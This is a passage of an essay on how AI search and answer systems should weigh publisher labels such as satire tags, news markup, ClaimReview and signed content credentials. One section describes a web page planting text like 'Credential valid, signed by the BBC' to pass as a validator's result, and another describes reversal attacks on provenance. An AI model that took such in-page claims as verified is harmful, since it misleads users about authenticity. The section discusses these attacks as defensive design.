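The visibility rule gives sceptics another argument. If markup may only repeat what is on the page, a program that can read the page doesn't need it. John Mueller of Google has made this point about llms.txt, a proposed file in which a site presents its main content to AI systems. In Search Engine Journal's *Google Says LLMs.Txt Comparable To Keywords Meta Tag*, he compares the file to the keywords tag, because both contain a site owner's claims about the site. A program would have to check those claims against the site anyway, so he asks, "why not just check the site directly?" His colleague Gary Illyes drew the same parallel, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2025).

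The argument is weaker for satire. A list of keywords repeats what a reader can find on the page, but a satire label may be the only sign that a deadpan article is a joke. It isn't clear how Google's rule would treat a prank that its publisher tagged as satire in the page's code but presented to readers as news until the afternoon.

### When a label carries no information

The keywords story is one instance of an argument that can be put exactly. Suppose a system wants to know whether a page is honest, and the page carries a label. By Bayes' rule,

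odds of honesty after seeing the label = odds before × P(label | honest) ÷ P(label | dishonest)

where the last two terms are the shares of honest and of dishonest pages that carry the label. If the shares are equal, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not move.

Suppose that of 1,000 pages that look like news reports, 900 are genuine and 100 are invented. If all of them carry the ReportageNewsArticle tag, a tagged page has a 90% chance of being genuine, the same as if there were no tag. Now suppose honest publishers are as lazy as Doctorow expected and tag only half of the genuine pages, while the makers of the fakes are more careful and tag 90 of their 100. Then 450 of the 540 tagged pages are genuine, or 83%, so the tag is mild evidence that a page is fake.

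The argument requires three conditions to be true at once. Publishers must be able to add the label without expense, effort or later punishment if it is false. The system must respond to the label in a way publishers want, such as by citing the page. And dishonest publishers must want that response at least as much as honest ones do.

If AI developers build systems that reward a label, they will give liars a reason to fake it. As long as no software acts on a label, liars have no reason to use it, and it may be quite accurate. So a survey that found most of today's labels to be true would not show that they would stay true once AI systems began to act on them. The search engine Lycos, for example, adopted the keywords tag in 1997 and dropped it the next year.

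All three conditions hold for NewsArticle and ReportageNewsArticle. These labels are free to add, and a propagandist would want them at least as much as a newspaper does. The conditions also hold for ClaimReview, unless the system has already decided which fact-checkers to trust. In that case, the markup is only a convenient way to read their verdicts.

Satire and advertising tags are easier to trust because a publisher who adds one normally gives something up. The same is true of an admission that AI made a picture, but *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of how creators credit their use of AI on social media, describes a way to exploit that trust. Someone could admit to using AI to remove a small object from an image and hide the fact that AI had generated the whole thing, so that the minor admission makes the deception more believable. Some of the disclosures in the study were plainly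 unreliable without any sign of deceit. One creator selected "audio cleanup" for three posts that contained only images.

The argument that false labels are easy to attach applies only partly to content credentials, because putting a trusted signature on a new picture takes money or effort. It still applies to whatever the signer chooses to state.

Some claims are also easy to check, which makes lying riskier. Search Engine Land replied to Mueller that the keywords tag let owners declare anything without proof, whereas llms.txt lists real addresses that a program can visit. This is fair, but it implies that visiting the addresses, rather than reading the list, settles the matter.

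Mueller has since added an objection that would apply even if everyone were honest. Search Engine Journal reported in June 2026 his view that AI systems "by design, can't trust" a site's description of itself when they choose between sites, because every site can recommend itself. He saw more use for such a file once an agent had arrived, for instance to buy a photograph, and needed to know how the site worked. A satire tag is closer to this second use, because it is meant to affect how a system reads the page, not whether it prefers the humour site to others.

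### Judging the page instead

Sceptics would instead read the text, check the source's record, and see whether other sources agree. Brin and Page had already sketched the second of these checks. They used "external meta information" to mean facts about a document that it doesn't contain, such as its source's reputation, its popularity and the citations it receives. They also indexed the words that other sites used when linking to a page, and collected more than 259 million such links from a crawl of 24 million pages. A page's owner can't easily write this link text because it appears on other people's sites.

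Google's AI search still works broadly in this way. Google says in its current guide for website owners that its AI features retrieve pages through the ordinary ranking systems and rely on other systems to block spam. It also says that these features require no special schema.org markup, and that Google Search does not use llms.txt or similar files. The guide does not rule out that the software reads satire tags, but it gives publishers no reason to think that adding one would help.

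Google's changes after AI Overviews recommended eating rocks in May 2024 are the nearest thing to a public test of this approach. Google said it had designed the feature to show only information that top web results backed up, and that the errors came from misread queries, misread language and a shortage of good pages. It limited satire and humour, and improved its detection of nonsensical questions so that they would not trigger Overviews. It also restricted the use of user-generated content, such as forum posts, where it might mislead. It held Overviews back for kinds of query where they had not proved helpful, and tightened its existing controls on health. It already aimed to show no Overviews for hard news.

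None of the changes Google described relies on a publisher's label. Several of them stop the system from answering, so it doesn't have to judge the page. That is a sensible precaution, but it suggests that Google did not expect its software to recognise every joke.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well the changes worked. In Google's tests, AI Overviews were about as accurate as its older featured snippets, and the company found content policy violations on fewer than one in seven million unique queries with an Overview. The second figure covers harmful or obscene material, so it can miss Overviews that are simply wrong. The Decoder's *Google admits flaws in its "AI overviews"* objected that only a thorough investigation by neutral parties could confirm or refute the company's claims.

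Checking a source's record and comparing its claims with other pages can both fail, so much of the judgment has to rest on the text itself. The rocks story had a respectable host and almost no competing pages, so neither check would have exposed it. People can also manipulate a source's standing. *Manipulating search engine algorithms* (Bar‐Ilan, 2007) describes "Google bombing", in which groups of users exploited Google's link-based ranking to raise a chosen page in the results for a particular search.

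### How well software recognises satire

Small models do fairly well when the question is narrow. Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2026), in *WISE*, trained ten of them to separate satire from fake news using 20,000 titles of Reddit posts, half of each kind. The best, MiniLM, classified 87.58% correctly, though the titles averaged only 83 characters. However, an AI system that answers questions needs to tell satire from sincere reporting more than from fake news, since it should not repeat either satire or fake news as fact.

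The even split matters too. Suppose a classifier were right 88% of the time on both satire and ordinary pages, and one page in 100 were satirical. Out of 10,000 pages, it would catch 88 of the 100 satirical pages and wrongly flag 1,188 of the 9,900 ordinary ones, so more than nine in ten of its flags would be wrong. A search engine that excluded flagged pages would lose a lot of real news.

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) gave models the harder task of classifying single sentences from Romanian news and satire sites. The names of people and places were removed, and some words were translated into English, German, French or Italian. Without special training, GPT-5 mini scored 69.5% and Gemma 4 31B scored 68.1%, where guessing would score around 50%. Training raised Gemma's score to 77.5%, or 72.6% on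 a smaller set checked by human annotators. These scores probably underestimate what a current search system could do, because neither model is among the strongest of late 2026 and a whole article gives far more clues than one altered sentence.

Smădu and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by McHardy and others that satire detectors had learned the characteristics of particular publications rather than those of satire. Such a detector would do well on a familiar humour site but badly on a rare satirical article in a local paper.

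The best models understand satire much better than small open models do, at least once they know it is satire. Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026), in *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, asked models to explain articles from The Onion and its Australian counterpart, the Betoota Advocate, and had another model mark the answers out of five. Two versions of GPT-5.6 averaged between 4.1 and 4.5 for identifying the real person or event behind the joke in 100 Betoota articles, and scored close to five for explaining how the joke worked. Four small open models averaged about two or less on the same identification task with the ordinary prompt. They often restated the invented characters and events as fact.

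A sceptic of labels can argue from this result that a model able to explain a joke that well hardly needs a tag to spot it. But the task presented every article as satire from the start, which is the information a tag would supply, so the scores don't show that GPT-5.6 would have spotted the jokes unprompted. *Phare* (2025), a safety benchmark, includes a test closer to the search engine's problem, which puts a question to a model as if in earnest and checks whether the model repeats the satirical answer as true. That test still doesn't show whether the model would recognise a satirical page returned by a search.

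Judging the content can also lead a system to reject true stories. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified 20.9% of genuine entertainment articles as fake, compared with 12.1% of genuine hard news. For DeepSeek-V3.2 the figures were 17.5% and 7.4%. Not every model showed the gap. Some of the errors seemed to occur because the model could not verify claims about private lives, or because it treated celebrity journalism as less reliable. A system that judged only the text would therefore penalise some honest publishers for covering entertainment.

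The hardest case for the sceptics is still the Cwmbran roundabouts story, which was plausible and appeared on a genuine news site. A careful system might have looked for the record on Guinness World Records' own site or noticed that the date was 1 April. Failing that, it could have attributed the record to Cwmbran Life instead of stating it as fact, or given no answer. Any of these would have worked without a tag, but a system that took this much care with every unconfirmed story from a small news site would mostly be doing so with true stories.

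## The case for treating a label as evidence of limited weight

A system can also treat a label as evidence without treating it as proof. The label's weight then depends on who wrote it, what they gain by it and how often labels of that kind are false. On this view, a satire tag on the Cwmbran roundabouts story would have been a strong reason not to repeat the record as fact, whereas a ReportageNewsArticle tag on the same page would have been almost no reason to believe it.

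Google already treats some labels as evidence of limited weight. Since 2005 site owners have been able to mark a link "nofollow" when they don't want to vouch for the page it leads to, and for nearly 15 years Google left those links out of its ranking. Google (2019) then added two more labels, "sponsored" for paid links and "ugc" for links that users post in comments and forums, and announced that it would treat all three as "hints" and weigh them with other signals. Ignoring the links had lost Google useful information, since the words in a link describe the page it leads to and odd patterns of linking can reveal manipulation. Google still expected to leave most of these links out of its ranking, so the main change was that it could now override a label.

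### What Microsoft counts as reliable

The most detailed version of this view for images, audio and video is in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, the Microsoft report cited earlier for its warning that trust in content depends on trust in its signer. Young and colleagues worked out what a checker should conclude when a credential, a watermark and a fingerprint give different results. They assumed favourable conditions, in which an online service makes the file, signs it in a secure data centre and keeps a copy of the manifest, and both the watermark and the fingerprint lead back to that copy. Even so, each check can have several outcomes, and they found that only 20 of the 60 combinations they listed deserved high confidence.

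All 20 high-confidence results depend on a signed manifest whose hash matches the file exactly. In 16 of them, the manifest is attached to the file. In the other four, the attached manifest is missing or doesn't match, perhaps because an attacker swapped it, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest that does match. A watermark alone is never enough for high confidence, and neither is a fingerprint, because two different pictures can have the same fingerprint. If the watermark survives but no hash matches, somebody has probably edited the file since it was signed. Young and colleagues would withhold weaker results like this from the public and give them to forensic investigators, who can compare them with other evidence.

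"High confidence" here applies only to what a valid signature establishes, not to whether the signer's statements are true. The report affirms their accuracy only when Microsoft signed the content and both generation and signing happened online.

The flood photograph from the first section would not qualify for high confidence, because the report rules that out for conventional cameras that sign offline, whose owners may be able to tamper with them. The owner of a personal computer can replace any program, including the one that writes the manifest. Phones are safer, since Android and iOS can detect when an owner has removed the built-in protections. Young and colleagues want cameras to sign inside secure hardware, and certificates to record how well protected the signing device was. A validator could then give less weight to a laptop's signature than to a data centre's, even if both signers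 were on the trust list.

This scheme's weak point is the order of its checks. Once the checker finds a valid manifest that matches the file, it stops, so the result is "high" even if the watermark has vanished or the fingerprint doesn't match. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) produced AI-generated images with valid manifests that mentioned only an ordinary edit, while the watermark still identified the images as synthetic. Checking both signals exposed the contradiction every time. They signed the manifests with certificates they had made themselves, which Microsoft's procedure would reject, but a signer on the trust list could also omit that an image was AI-generated. When the watermark decoder is available, there is good reason to check the watermark as well.

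Detection software can add another signal by judging from the pixels alone whether AI made an image. Microsoft's team speculates that its detectors could be about 95% accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them, and cites research in which off-the-shelf tools did much worse. Young and colleagues point out that the better a detector becomes, the more people will believe its mistakes. They would use detectors mainly for files with no usable credential or watermark.

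### Attacks that reverse the signal

The report pays special attention to "reversal attacks", which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. Someone who wants to discredit the flood photograph could open it in an AI editor, erase a twig and save it. The editor would truthfully sign a statement that AI modified part of the picture. A crude checker might then shorten this to "AI", making a real flood look fake. The report proposes showing a thumbnail of the original and marking the changed region, so viewers can see that only a twig was removed.

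An attacker can also make a real photograph look AI-generated by pasting a visible AI logo onto it, without altering the credential. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, a summary of the report, warns that people who trust such marks may not check the signed record.

An attacker can make an AI image look real by stripping its credential and watermark, taking a screen capture, and signing the capture with a stolen certificate, along with a false statement that a camera took it. A good validator will catch this if someone has reported the theft and the trust list is up to date. Young and colleagues concede that otherwise even a good validator may display the false statement.

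In their last example, the attacker changes the date in a photograph's ordinary, unsigned metadata to make an old disaster look current. Their checker ignores all unsigned metadata, so the false date has no effect on it. They therefore object to laws that require platforms to show any provenance data in a widely adopted format, as California's AI Transparency Act was due to do from January 2027, because platforms might display altered metadata.

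### How far a satire tag should move the estimate

A hash either matches or it doesn't. A satire tag has nothing comparable to check, so its weight has to come from how often publishers use it truthfully and how often falsely. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 2% of pages are satire, that satirists tag 10% of their pages, and that 0.01% of all other pages carry the tag by mistake or on purpose. Out of a million pages:

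- 20,000 are satire, and 2,000 of these have the tag.
- 980,000 are not satire, and 98 of these have the tag.

Finding the tag raises the probability that a page is satire from 2% to 2,000 ÷ (2,000 + 98), or about 95%. Of the 997,902 untagged pages, 18,000 are satire, or about 1.8%, so not finding the tag barely changes the estimate.

If the false tagging rate rises to 1%, the number of ordinary pages with the tag goes from 98 to 9,800, and the probability that a tagged page is satire falls to 2,000 ÷ 11,800, or about 17%. As with the satire classifier's false alarms, this happens because ordinary pages far outnumber satirical ones, here by 49 to 1.

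A tag this weak can still be useful when combined with other evidence. By Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. The tag's ratio is now 10% ÷ 1%, or 10. The classifier imagined earlier, which was right 88% of the time on both kinds of page, has a ratio of 88 ÷ 12, or about 7.3. Starting from odds of 2 to 98, the classifier alone would raise the probability to about 13%, the tag alone to about 17%, and the two together to about 60%. The combined figure holds only if the two make unrelated mistakes. If most of the falsely tagged pages were light-hearted columns, the classifier would probably get many of the same pages wrong, and 60% would be too high.

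A developer can use the method without knowing all of these rates. They could have people read a few hundred tagged pages and count how many are satire, but they would have to repeat the count as publishers' habits changed.

### When a badge lowers the odds

Like the ReportageNewsArticle tag in the previous section, a badge for trustworthy journalism can count against a page. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 900 of 1,000 pages are sound and 100 are deceptive, and that 30% of the sound pages and 60% of the deceptive ones display the badge. A page with the badge then has about an 82% chance of being sound (270 ÷ 330), and a page without it has a 94% chance (630 ÷ 670).

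Something like this happened with the privacy seals websites bought in the 2000s. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised. SiteAdvisor's software entered a fresh email address in each site's forms to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware. Of the sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, 94.6% passed as trustworthy, compared with 97.5% of sites without one. The gap remained when Edelman looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

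TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. These figures describe TRUSTe's efforts more than its members' later behaviour. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things that TRUSTe's rules did not restrict, such as heavy emailing and bundled adware. Edelman answered that ordinary users took the seal as a general sign of good practice.

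A rival seal, BBBOnline's, did better than TRUSTe's, with 284 of its 287 sites (99%) trustworthy. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves, while BBBOnline also required membership of a local Better Business Bureau and a satisfactory complaints record. The difference could be chance, since only three BBBOnline sites were untrustworthy. The scheme also later closed to new applicants. Still, the result suggests that a flattering label can be informative if someone other than the publisher does real checking before granting it.

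It doesn't follow that an AI system should penalize pages for having a badge. In the invented example, most pages with the badge are sound, and honest publishers would drop it once they noticed the penalty. Giving the badge no weight is simpler, and the system can still check who issued it.

### Labels that cost the publisher something

Labels that seem to go against a publisher's interest, such as satire and advertising tags, deserve more weight than flattering ones only if they do harm the publisher. Some evidence suggests that they reduce credibility. Ohio State University's *Garrett and Poulsen Publish "Flagging Facebook Falsehoods"* (2019) describes two studies in which people were more likely to see inaccurate Facebook posts as false if the posts were labeled as humor than if they were labeled as flagged by fact-checkers. The evidence on AI labels is less consistent. *AI labeling reduces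 the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports the effect in its title but also cites earlier experiments that found no significant change in credibility or quality.

Unlike these labels, which readers could see, a SatiricalArticle tag is invisible to them, so it doesn't put them off. It reduces the publisher's reach only when software acts on it. Until then, a publisher loses nothing by adding an honest-looking tag, though it also has little to gain by faking one.

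A stronger objection is that a satire tag can protect its publisher. Google may penalize a site that doesn't mark an advertiser's link, so the "sponsored" label protects the site even though the link may then earn the advertiser no credit in search rankings. A publisher of false news could similarly use a satire tag to defend itself when a platform objects, as the Facebook network that Funke described might have done.

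One answer is to let the tag count only against the publisher. Google does roughly this with links. If someone wrongly marks an ordinary link as sponsored, at worst Google doesn't count it, and Google objects only when a sponsored link is left unmarked. An AI system could treat a satire tag as a reason not to repeat the story as fact, without rewarding the publisher with, for example, an exemption from misinformation rules or a better reputation for candour.

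A system that trusts satire tags could still lose true stories. A company could hide a product recall by tagging the notice as satire, but it can already ask search engines not to index the page. An intruder who can edit another publisher's site is more worrying, because readers would not notice a tag that kept a true report out of AI answers. False tags can also result from carelessness. At the 1% rate in the example, a system that dropped every tagged page would be wrong 83% of the time. It would do better to look for confirmation elsewhere before discarding a story.

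### When there is no label

When few publishers use a label, its absence means very little. If 2% of pages are satire and satirists tag 10% of them, an untagged page still has a 1.8% chance of being satire. If satirists tagged 95%, that chance would fall to about 0.1%, and a missing tag would be worth noticing. Adoption of both satire tags and content credentials is far below that level.

If a system ignores missing credentials, an attacker can remove a file's credential and have the file treated like any other. The system can partly address this by considering whether the supposed source usually signs its media. The NSA and its partner agencies observe that consistently signing media makes it harder for others to pass off fakes of the signer as genuine. An unsigned video of a minister whose office signs everything should therefore raise suspicion, but an unsigned clip from a bystander should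 not. Young and colleagues are particularly concerned about people who film human rights abuses without the right equipment. Because platforms often strip credentials on upload, the system should also look for the original on the minister's own site before drawing a conclusion.

People tend to read too much into a missing label. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 participants to judge news posts with images. As intended, AI labels made participants less inclined to believe false claims that came with AI-generated images. But participants also became more inclined to believe false claims with human-made images, and more hesitant about true claims with labelled AI images. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier research in which unlabelled items gained credibility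 when others carried warnings, even after the researchers had explained the labelling policy.

None of this shows that language models make the same mistake, but an assistant that replies "no AI label found" could easily lead its user to make it. Young and colleagues suggest showing the public only high-confidence results, to reduce confusion and overreliance. But an assistant asked whether a photograph is real can't stay silent, so it would have to add that most files, including genuine photographs, still have no credential.

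### Checking signatures outside the model

A separate validator has to check any signature, and its result should reach the model through a channel that the web page cannot write to. Otherwise a page could include the sentence "Credential valid, signed by the BBC", and the model would have to tell it apart from the validator's real result. Besides whether the signature passed, the model needs to know what the signer stated and which part of the picture changed, as the erased twig shows. It also needs to know the security level of the signing device, because of the problem of offline cameras.

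Attackers can also target the separate program. Young and colleagues warn that on a user's own machine, an attacker could intercept a correct result and pass on a false one. Running the validator in a data centre or a protected part of the operating system reduces this risk, but using a data centre means the user must send the file to someone else. The model can also misread an accurate report from a separate validator.

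### Taking unsigned labels as the page's own claim

Schema.org markup has no signature, so a system should give it about the same weight as a sentence on the page. A SatiricalArticle tag then means that the site describes the story as satire. Google gives similar advice to the people it pays to rate search results. Ahrefs' *Google’s Quality Raters Guidelines Demystified for SEOs* quotes Google's remark that "many websites are eager to tell users how great they are", and Google tells raters to check a site's reputation in news articles, Wikipedia and independent ratings.

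Treating a satire tag as a claim doesn't require doubting it. Nobody knows better than the author whether a story is a joke, and people's statements about their own intentions are usually better evidence than their statements about their own reliability. But the system needs to keep track of who made the claim. If ResFrac had put a NewsArticle tag on its copy of the rocks story, the tag would not have shown whether The Onion meant it as a joke.

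Unsigned claims can also earn trust through a record of accuracy. Many sites publish a sitemap, a list of their pages for search engines, which can give the date each page last changed and a score for its importance. According to Google's *Sitemaps ping endpoint is going away* (2023), Google uses the dates to decide when to revisit pages if they are consistently accurate. If a site keeps giving yesterday's date for a page that last changed seven years ago, Google will eventually stop trusting its dates. Google ignores the importance scores because it found that they generally did not reflect a page's real priority.

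Finely graded weights may not be practical, however. Search Engine Journal reported that when someone asked whether Google had a reputation system for these dates, Gary Illyes replied, "It's binary: we either trust it or we don't". A yes-or-no decision for each site makes sense if errors cluster by site, and they seem to. Microsoft's Bing found that 79% of sitemaps with dates had them right and 18% had them wrong, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On lastmod Tag In XML Sitemap*. In the same article, Google's John Mueller explained that some publishing software stamps the current time on every page, which makes all of a site's dates useless.

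An AI system could make the same kind of decision about a humour site that has tagged hundreds of stories. Cwmbran Life publishes one joke a year, so the system would have almost no record to judge it by. It would have to rely instead on the fact that a local news site has little to gain by calling its own story a joke.

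## How widely satire and fact-check markup is used

Labels are more useful to AI systems when more publishers add them. Nobody seems to have published a count of satire tags. The use of ClaimReview, a type of fact-check markup, is better documented because Google displayed it in search results for most of a decade, and occasionally released figures, before dropping it in 2025.

### Counting satire tags

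Schema.org introduced SatiricalArticle in August 2017, along with types for opinion, background, reportage and advertising. Brickley had first suggested the idea on a mailing list five years earlier. Until the 2017 release, the vocabulary had defined NewsArticle simply as "a news article", according to *Schema.org 3.3* (2017).

The obvious place to look for its use is the monthly data that Google began sharing with schema.org in 2026. These figures count domains, not pages, so a site that uses a type on 100 pages counts once. They also come as ranges. According to *About Usage Statistics*, exact counts jump around from day to day as servers fail and recover, and could help outsiders work out how search engines crawl the web. The trade publication PPC Land went through the first release, for May 2026, in *Google and Schema.org finally show how the web uses structured data* (2026). Some of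 the types it placed were:

| Domains using the type | Examples |
|---|---|
| More than 10 million | WebPage, Organization, Person |
| 1 million to 10 million | Article, BlogPosting, FAQPage |
| 100,000 to 1 million | NewsArticle, HowTo |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | Recipe, PodcastEpisode |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | ClaimReview, Claim |
| Fewer than 1,000 | CorrectionComment |

The figure for NewsArticle looks about right, since Similarweb's *NewsArticle Schema Entity Market Share & Usage Stats* (2025) found 292,613 websites using it in December 2025. PPC Land did not say where SatiricalArticle falls. Of the 958 types in the release, 485 are on fewer than 1,000 domains, and the satire tag is probably one of them, but that range could mean 900 humour sites use it or hardly any do. Counting by domain would also give Cwmbran Life, which publishes one joke a year, the same weight as The Onion.

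Web Data Commons, a research project that extracts structured data from a public archive of web pages, has no ready-made subset for news in its October 2024 release. Brinkmann announced that the release held 74 billion statements, with subsets for 50 popular types such as products, events and job postings. Sulaiman (2026), in *Request*, asked the project for its NewsArticle data for research on fact-checking. Chris Bizer replied that the team had not extracted that subset and lacked the capacity to do it now. Brickley had suggested a subset for ClaimReview and MediaReview in the thread where Brinkmann and Bizer (2023) announced an earlier release. A researcher could presumably still count satire tags in the full files, which total 1.4 terabytes.

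Older data from the same project give some indication of how publishers use the related news types. *Schema.org: How is It Used?* (Dang, Gaignard and colleagues, 2023) examined 776 types in an October 2021 crawl of 35 million websites and calculated how many properties publishers filled in for each. The average across all types was about five. Review articles, reportage, analysis and advertiser content were all in the top ten, with 13 to 15 each. So some publishers do use the narrower types, and describe their articles in detail when they do. Some even label their advertising, against their own interest. But a handful of careful publishers could produce these averages, and the paper gives no count for satire.

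Web Almanac's *Structured data* found JSON-LD on 41% of pages in 2024, up from 34% in 2022, so a general lack of markup can't explain the shortage of evidence. The worked example above used an invented figure of 10% for the share of satirists who tagged their pages, and we don't yet have a real number to replace it.

### What news sites declare

There is better evidence of what ordinary news publishers do. *How the Top 50 US News Sites Handle Their Own JSON-LD* (2026) took one recent article from each of 50 large American news sites without paywalls and extracted its JSON-LD. On 30 June 2026 the main types were:

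- NewsArticle on 46 sites
- plain Article on three: ProPublica, Reason and Engadget
- OpinionNewsArticle on one, RealClearPolitics
- no markup at all on one, Mother Jones

These add up to 51 rather than 50, so there is a small counting error. The sample is also thin, at one article per site, and it includes no humour sites, so it can't show whether satirists use the satire tag. It does show that big newsrooms rarely use the more specific tags. None of the 50 articles used ReportageNewsArticle as its main type, although most of these sites would surely describe their reporting that way. The sceptics' worry about propagandists adopting that tag is therefore about the future, since even the publishers with the best claim to it mostly don't use it now.

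The sites' markup had no syntax errors, and nearly every article had the headline, image, date, author and publisher that Google asks for. The BBC's block was only 541 bytes long, but it had everything Google needs to display an article. Publishers seem to write only the markup that a major user of that markup has asked for, and Google has never asked for a precise news genre in the same way.

Some newsrooms may already keep the missing information elsewhere. NBC News's page included a second block of data, described in the code as "additional taxonomy that helps us with analytics", with fields for the section, label, sponsor and content classification. The label and sponsor fields were empty on this article, but their presence suggests that NBC's publishing system can record that a company paid for a story. An AI system looking for AdvertiserContentArticle wouldn't find that information,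 because NBC puts it in its own fields.

### Facebook's satire labels

In 2014, Facebook tried adding its own satire labels. When somebody clicked on an Onion article in their News Feed, Facebook showed related links underneath, and it began putting "[Satire]" in front of those from The Onion. A Facebook spokesperson told Columbia Journalism Review that users had asked for a clearer way to tell satire from real news (*Facebook to Onion readers*, 2014). The magazine complained in its subheading that such labels save embarrassment "but kill the joke".

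*Facebook adds 'satire' tag*, in The Christian Science Monitor, quotes a Facebook statement that called the tag "a small test." According to Gizmodo Australia, Onion stories had no label when friends or The Onion's own page shared them. Stories from ClickHole, a BuzzFeed parody with the same owner as The Onion, also appeared without one. Facebook did not explain how it picked the stories to label, but it can't have relied on SatiricalArticle, which was introduced three years later. The omission of ClickHole is what one would expect if Facebook used an incomplete list of known satire sites.

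Facebook later gave more weight to fact-checkers' ratings. The fact-checking company Lead Stories explained in its *Satire Policy* why it mattered whether a debunked story was rated satire or false. Readers would learn from either rating that the story was untrue, but Facebook showed content rated "False" to fewer people, warned users who tried to share it, and could act against pages that kept publishing such content. A satire rating could therefore protect a humour site from a penalty, and an outsider decided whether the site deserved that rating. This is safer than accepting a publisher's own claim to be satire, but it works only if the platform is willing to act on fact-checkers' ratings. Meta, Facebook's owner, ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in January 2025, and Full Fact understood that it would eventually do the same worldwide.

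### ClaimReview's ten years on Google

Unlike the satire tag, ClaimReview had a large company that visibly rewarded publishers for using it. After Kessler and others created it in 2015, Google was the first to display it, and Bing, Facebook and others followed, according to Data Commons, a Google project for sharing public data. Google's search results showed the claim, the verdict and the fact-checker's name, so a searcher could learn that a rumour was false without opening the article.

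Google also used the markup in Google News, image search and YouTube, and in a special section for fact checks about COVID-19, according to a writer who had worked on ClaimReview at Google. beSpacific's *Google Ends Support For ClaimReview* reproduces part of the writer's account from the publication Indicator. In May 2018, Data Commons released an open collection of fact checks for researchers, drawn at first from a small group of publishers. It widened the collection after academics asked for regular updates and an easier way for people without technical skills to add the markup. With Google's backing, Full Fact also built a free plugin for WordPress, the publishing software.

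Google has released few figures on how often fact checks appear, but those figures are large. Search Engine Journal's *Google Serves 11 Million Fact Checked Articles Per Day* reported that in 2019 fact checks appeared more than 11 million times a day, or roughly 4 billion times a year, in Search worldwide and in Google News in Brazil, France, India, the UK and the US. Google told the European Commission that fact-check snippets appeared 120 million times to people in the EU in the first half of 2024, or about 660,000 times a day. The two figures cover different places and products, so they don't show whether use was falling. Both count appearances on a screen, and some people presumably scrolled past.

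Anyone could add ClaimReview to a page, but platforms could choose whether to display it. According to Poynter, Google highlighted reputable news sources, including PolitiFact, FactCheck.org, Maldita in Spain and Chequeado in Argentina. An AI system that read the markup directly would have to make this selection itself.

### Why Google stopped

On 12 June 2025, Google (2025) announced that it would phase out the display of seven kinds of structured data, including ClaimReview, vehicle listings and estimated salaries. It had found in its analysis that they were "not commonly used in Search" and no longer added much for users. It said the change would not affect rankings and that other companies could keep using the markup.

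Fact-checkers found the reasoning hard to reconcile with the 120 million views, particularly since Google had recently praised the snippets in its reports to the EU. But Google handles so many searches that a feature can appear hundreds of thousands of times a day and still be rare. A Google spokesperson told Poynter that the change was a "minor cleanup" affecting a very small percentage of results, and that the company's tests had found no effect on traffic to the fact-checkers' pages.

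Google gave no details of its tests, so outsiders can't check them. If they were right, the display had not been bringing fact-checkers many extra visitors. The people who lost most were those who had read the verdict on the results page without clicking through, and a measure of traffic would not count them.

Nobody outside Google knows whether it had other reasons. Full Fact pointed to the race to build AI products and to pressure from the US administration to weaken moderation, but said it did not know why Google had acted. The writer in Indicator thought search based on language models had made the decision inevitable "in some ways", because Google no longer needed publishers to put the claim and the rating in separate fields. That is plausible for a model that can read the whole article. The writer also noted that Google had not mentioned a replacement fact-checking feature.

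Google gave fact-checkers no warning. Clara Jiménez Cruz of Maldita complained that the company had ended a ten-year collaboration without consulting the people who had supplied the fact checks for free. Other fact-checkers at their annual conference that month told Indicator they hadn't known about the plan but could have seen it coming.

In September Google also removed ClaimReview from its public tool for testing markup and from Search Console, which shows site owners how their pages perform in Google's results. Programs could still fetch the data through Search Console's API until December 2025. The removal got less attention than the June announcement, but it may affect the quality of the labels. A fact-checker who enters the rating scale backwards can no longer rely on Google's tools to catch problems in the markup, and no longer sees a report that would prompt someone to check it.

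### What is left

The markup still works, and Schema.org still defines it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Drops Support For Seven Existing Structured Data Markups* (2025) told site owners they could leave it in place, since Google would ignore it and other search engines might not. Google also planned to keep running Fact Check Explorer, its separate search tool for fact checks. Researchers study misinformation using the database built from the tagged fact checks, which number about 250,000.

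Adair argued that many products would use the database, "including some that haven't been invented yet", and that fact-checkers shouldn't let technology companies be the only ones with a database of fact-checks.

Products that use ClaimReview now are harder to find. Poynter reported that fact-checkers were guiding chatbots with ClaimReview but did not name the chatbots. Web Almanac's 2024 chapter describes structured data as crucial to AI-powered search, naming Bing Chat and Google's AI Overviews. But it also says the effect on AI search engines is still hard to assess, and its clearest examples are maps and restaurant listings. No major AI company seems to have said publicly that its assistant reads ClaimReview verdicts.

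There doesn't seem to be a public figure for new ClaimReview entries in 2026. In the May 2026 data, eleven months after Google's announcement, ClaimReview appears on between 1,000 and 10,000 domains. That count would include a site that stopped tagging in June 2025 but left its old articles online, or one that tagged a single page and never tried again. Unlike the domain count, a monthly count of newly tagged fact checks would show whether publishers had given up.

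### Reasons to keep labelling

Labeling an article takes a publisher time, and the label is useful only if somebody's software reads it. A fact-checking desk that publishes ten articles a week and spends five minutes on the markup for each would spend about 43 hours a year on it. Until June 2025, that markup could get the desk's verdicts shown to people who searched Google for the claims. Now it adds entries to a shared database, which may help researchers and future AI developers but does little for the desk. An editor who is short of staff could reasonably drop the markup while hoping that other publishers keep theirs.

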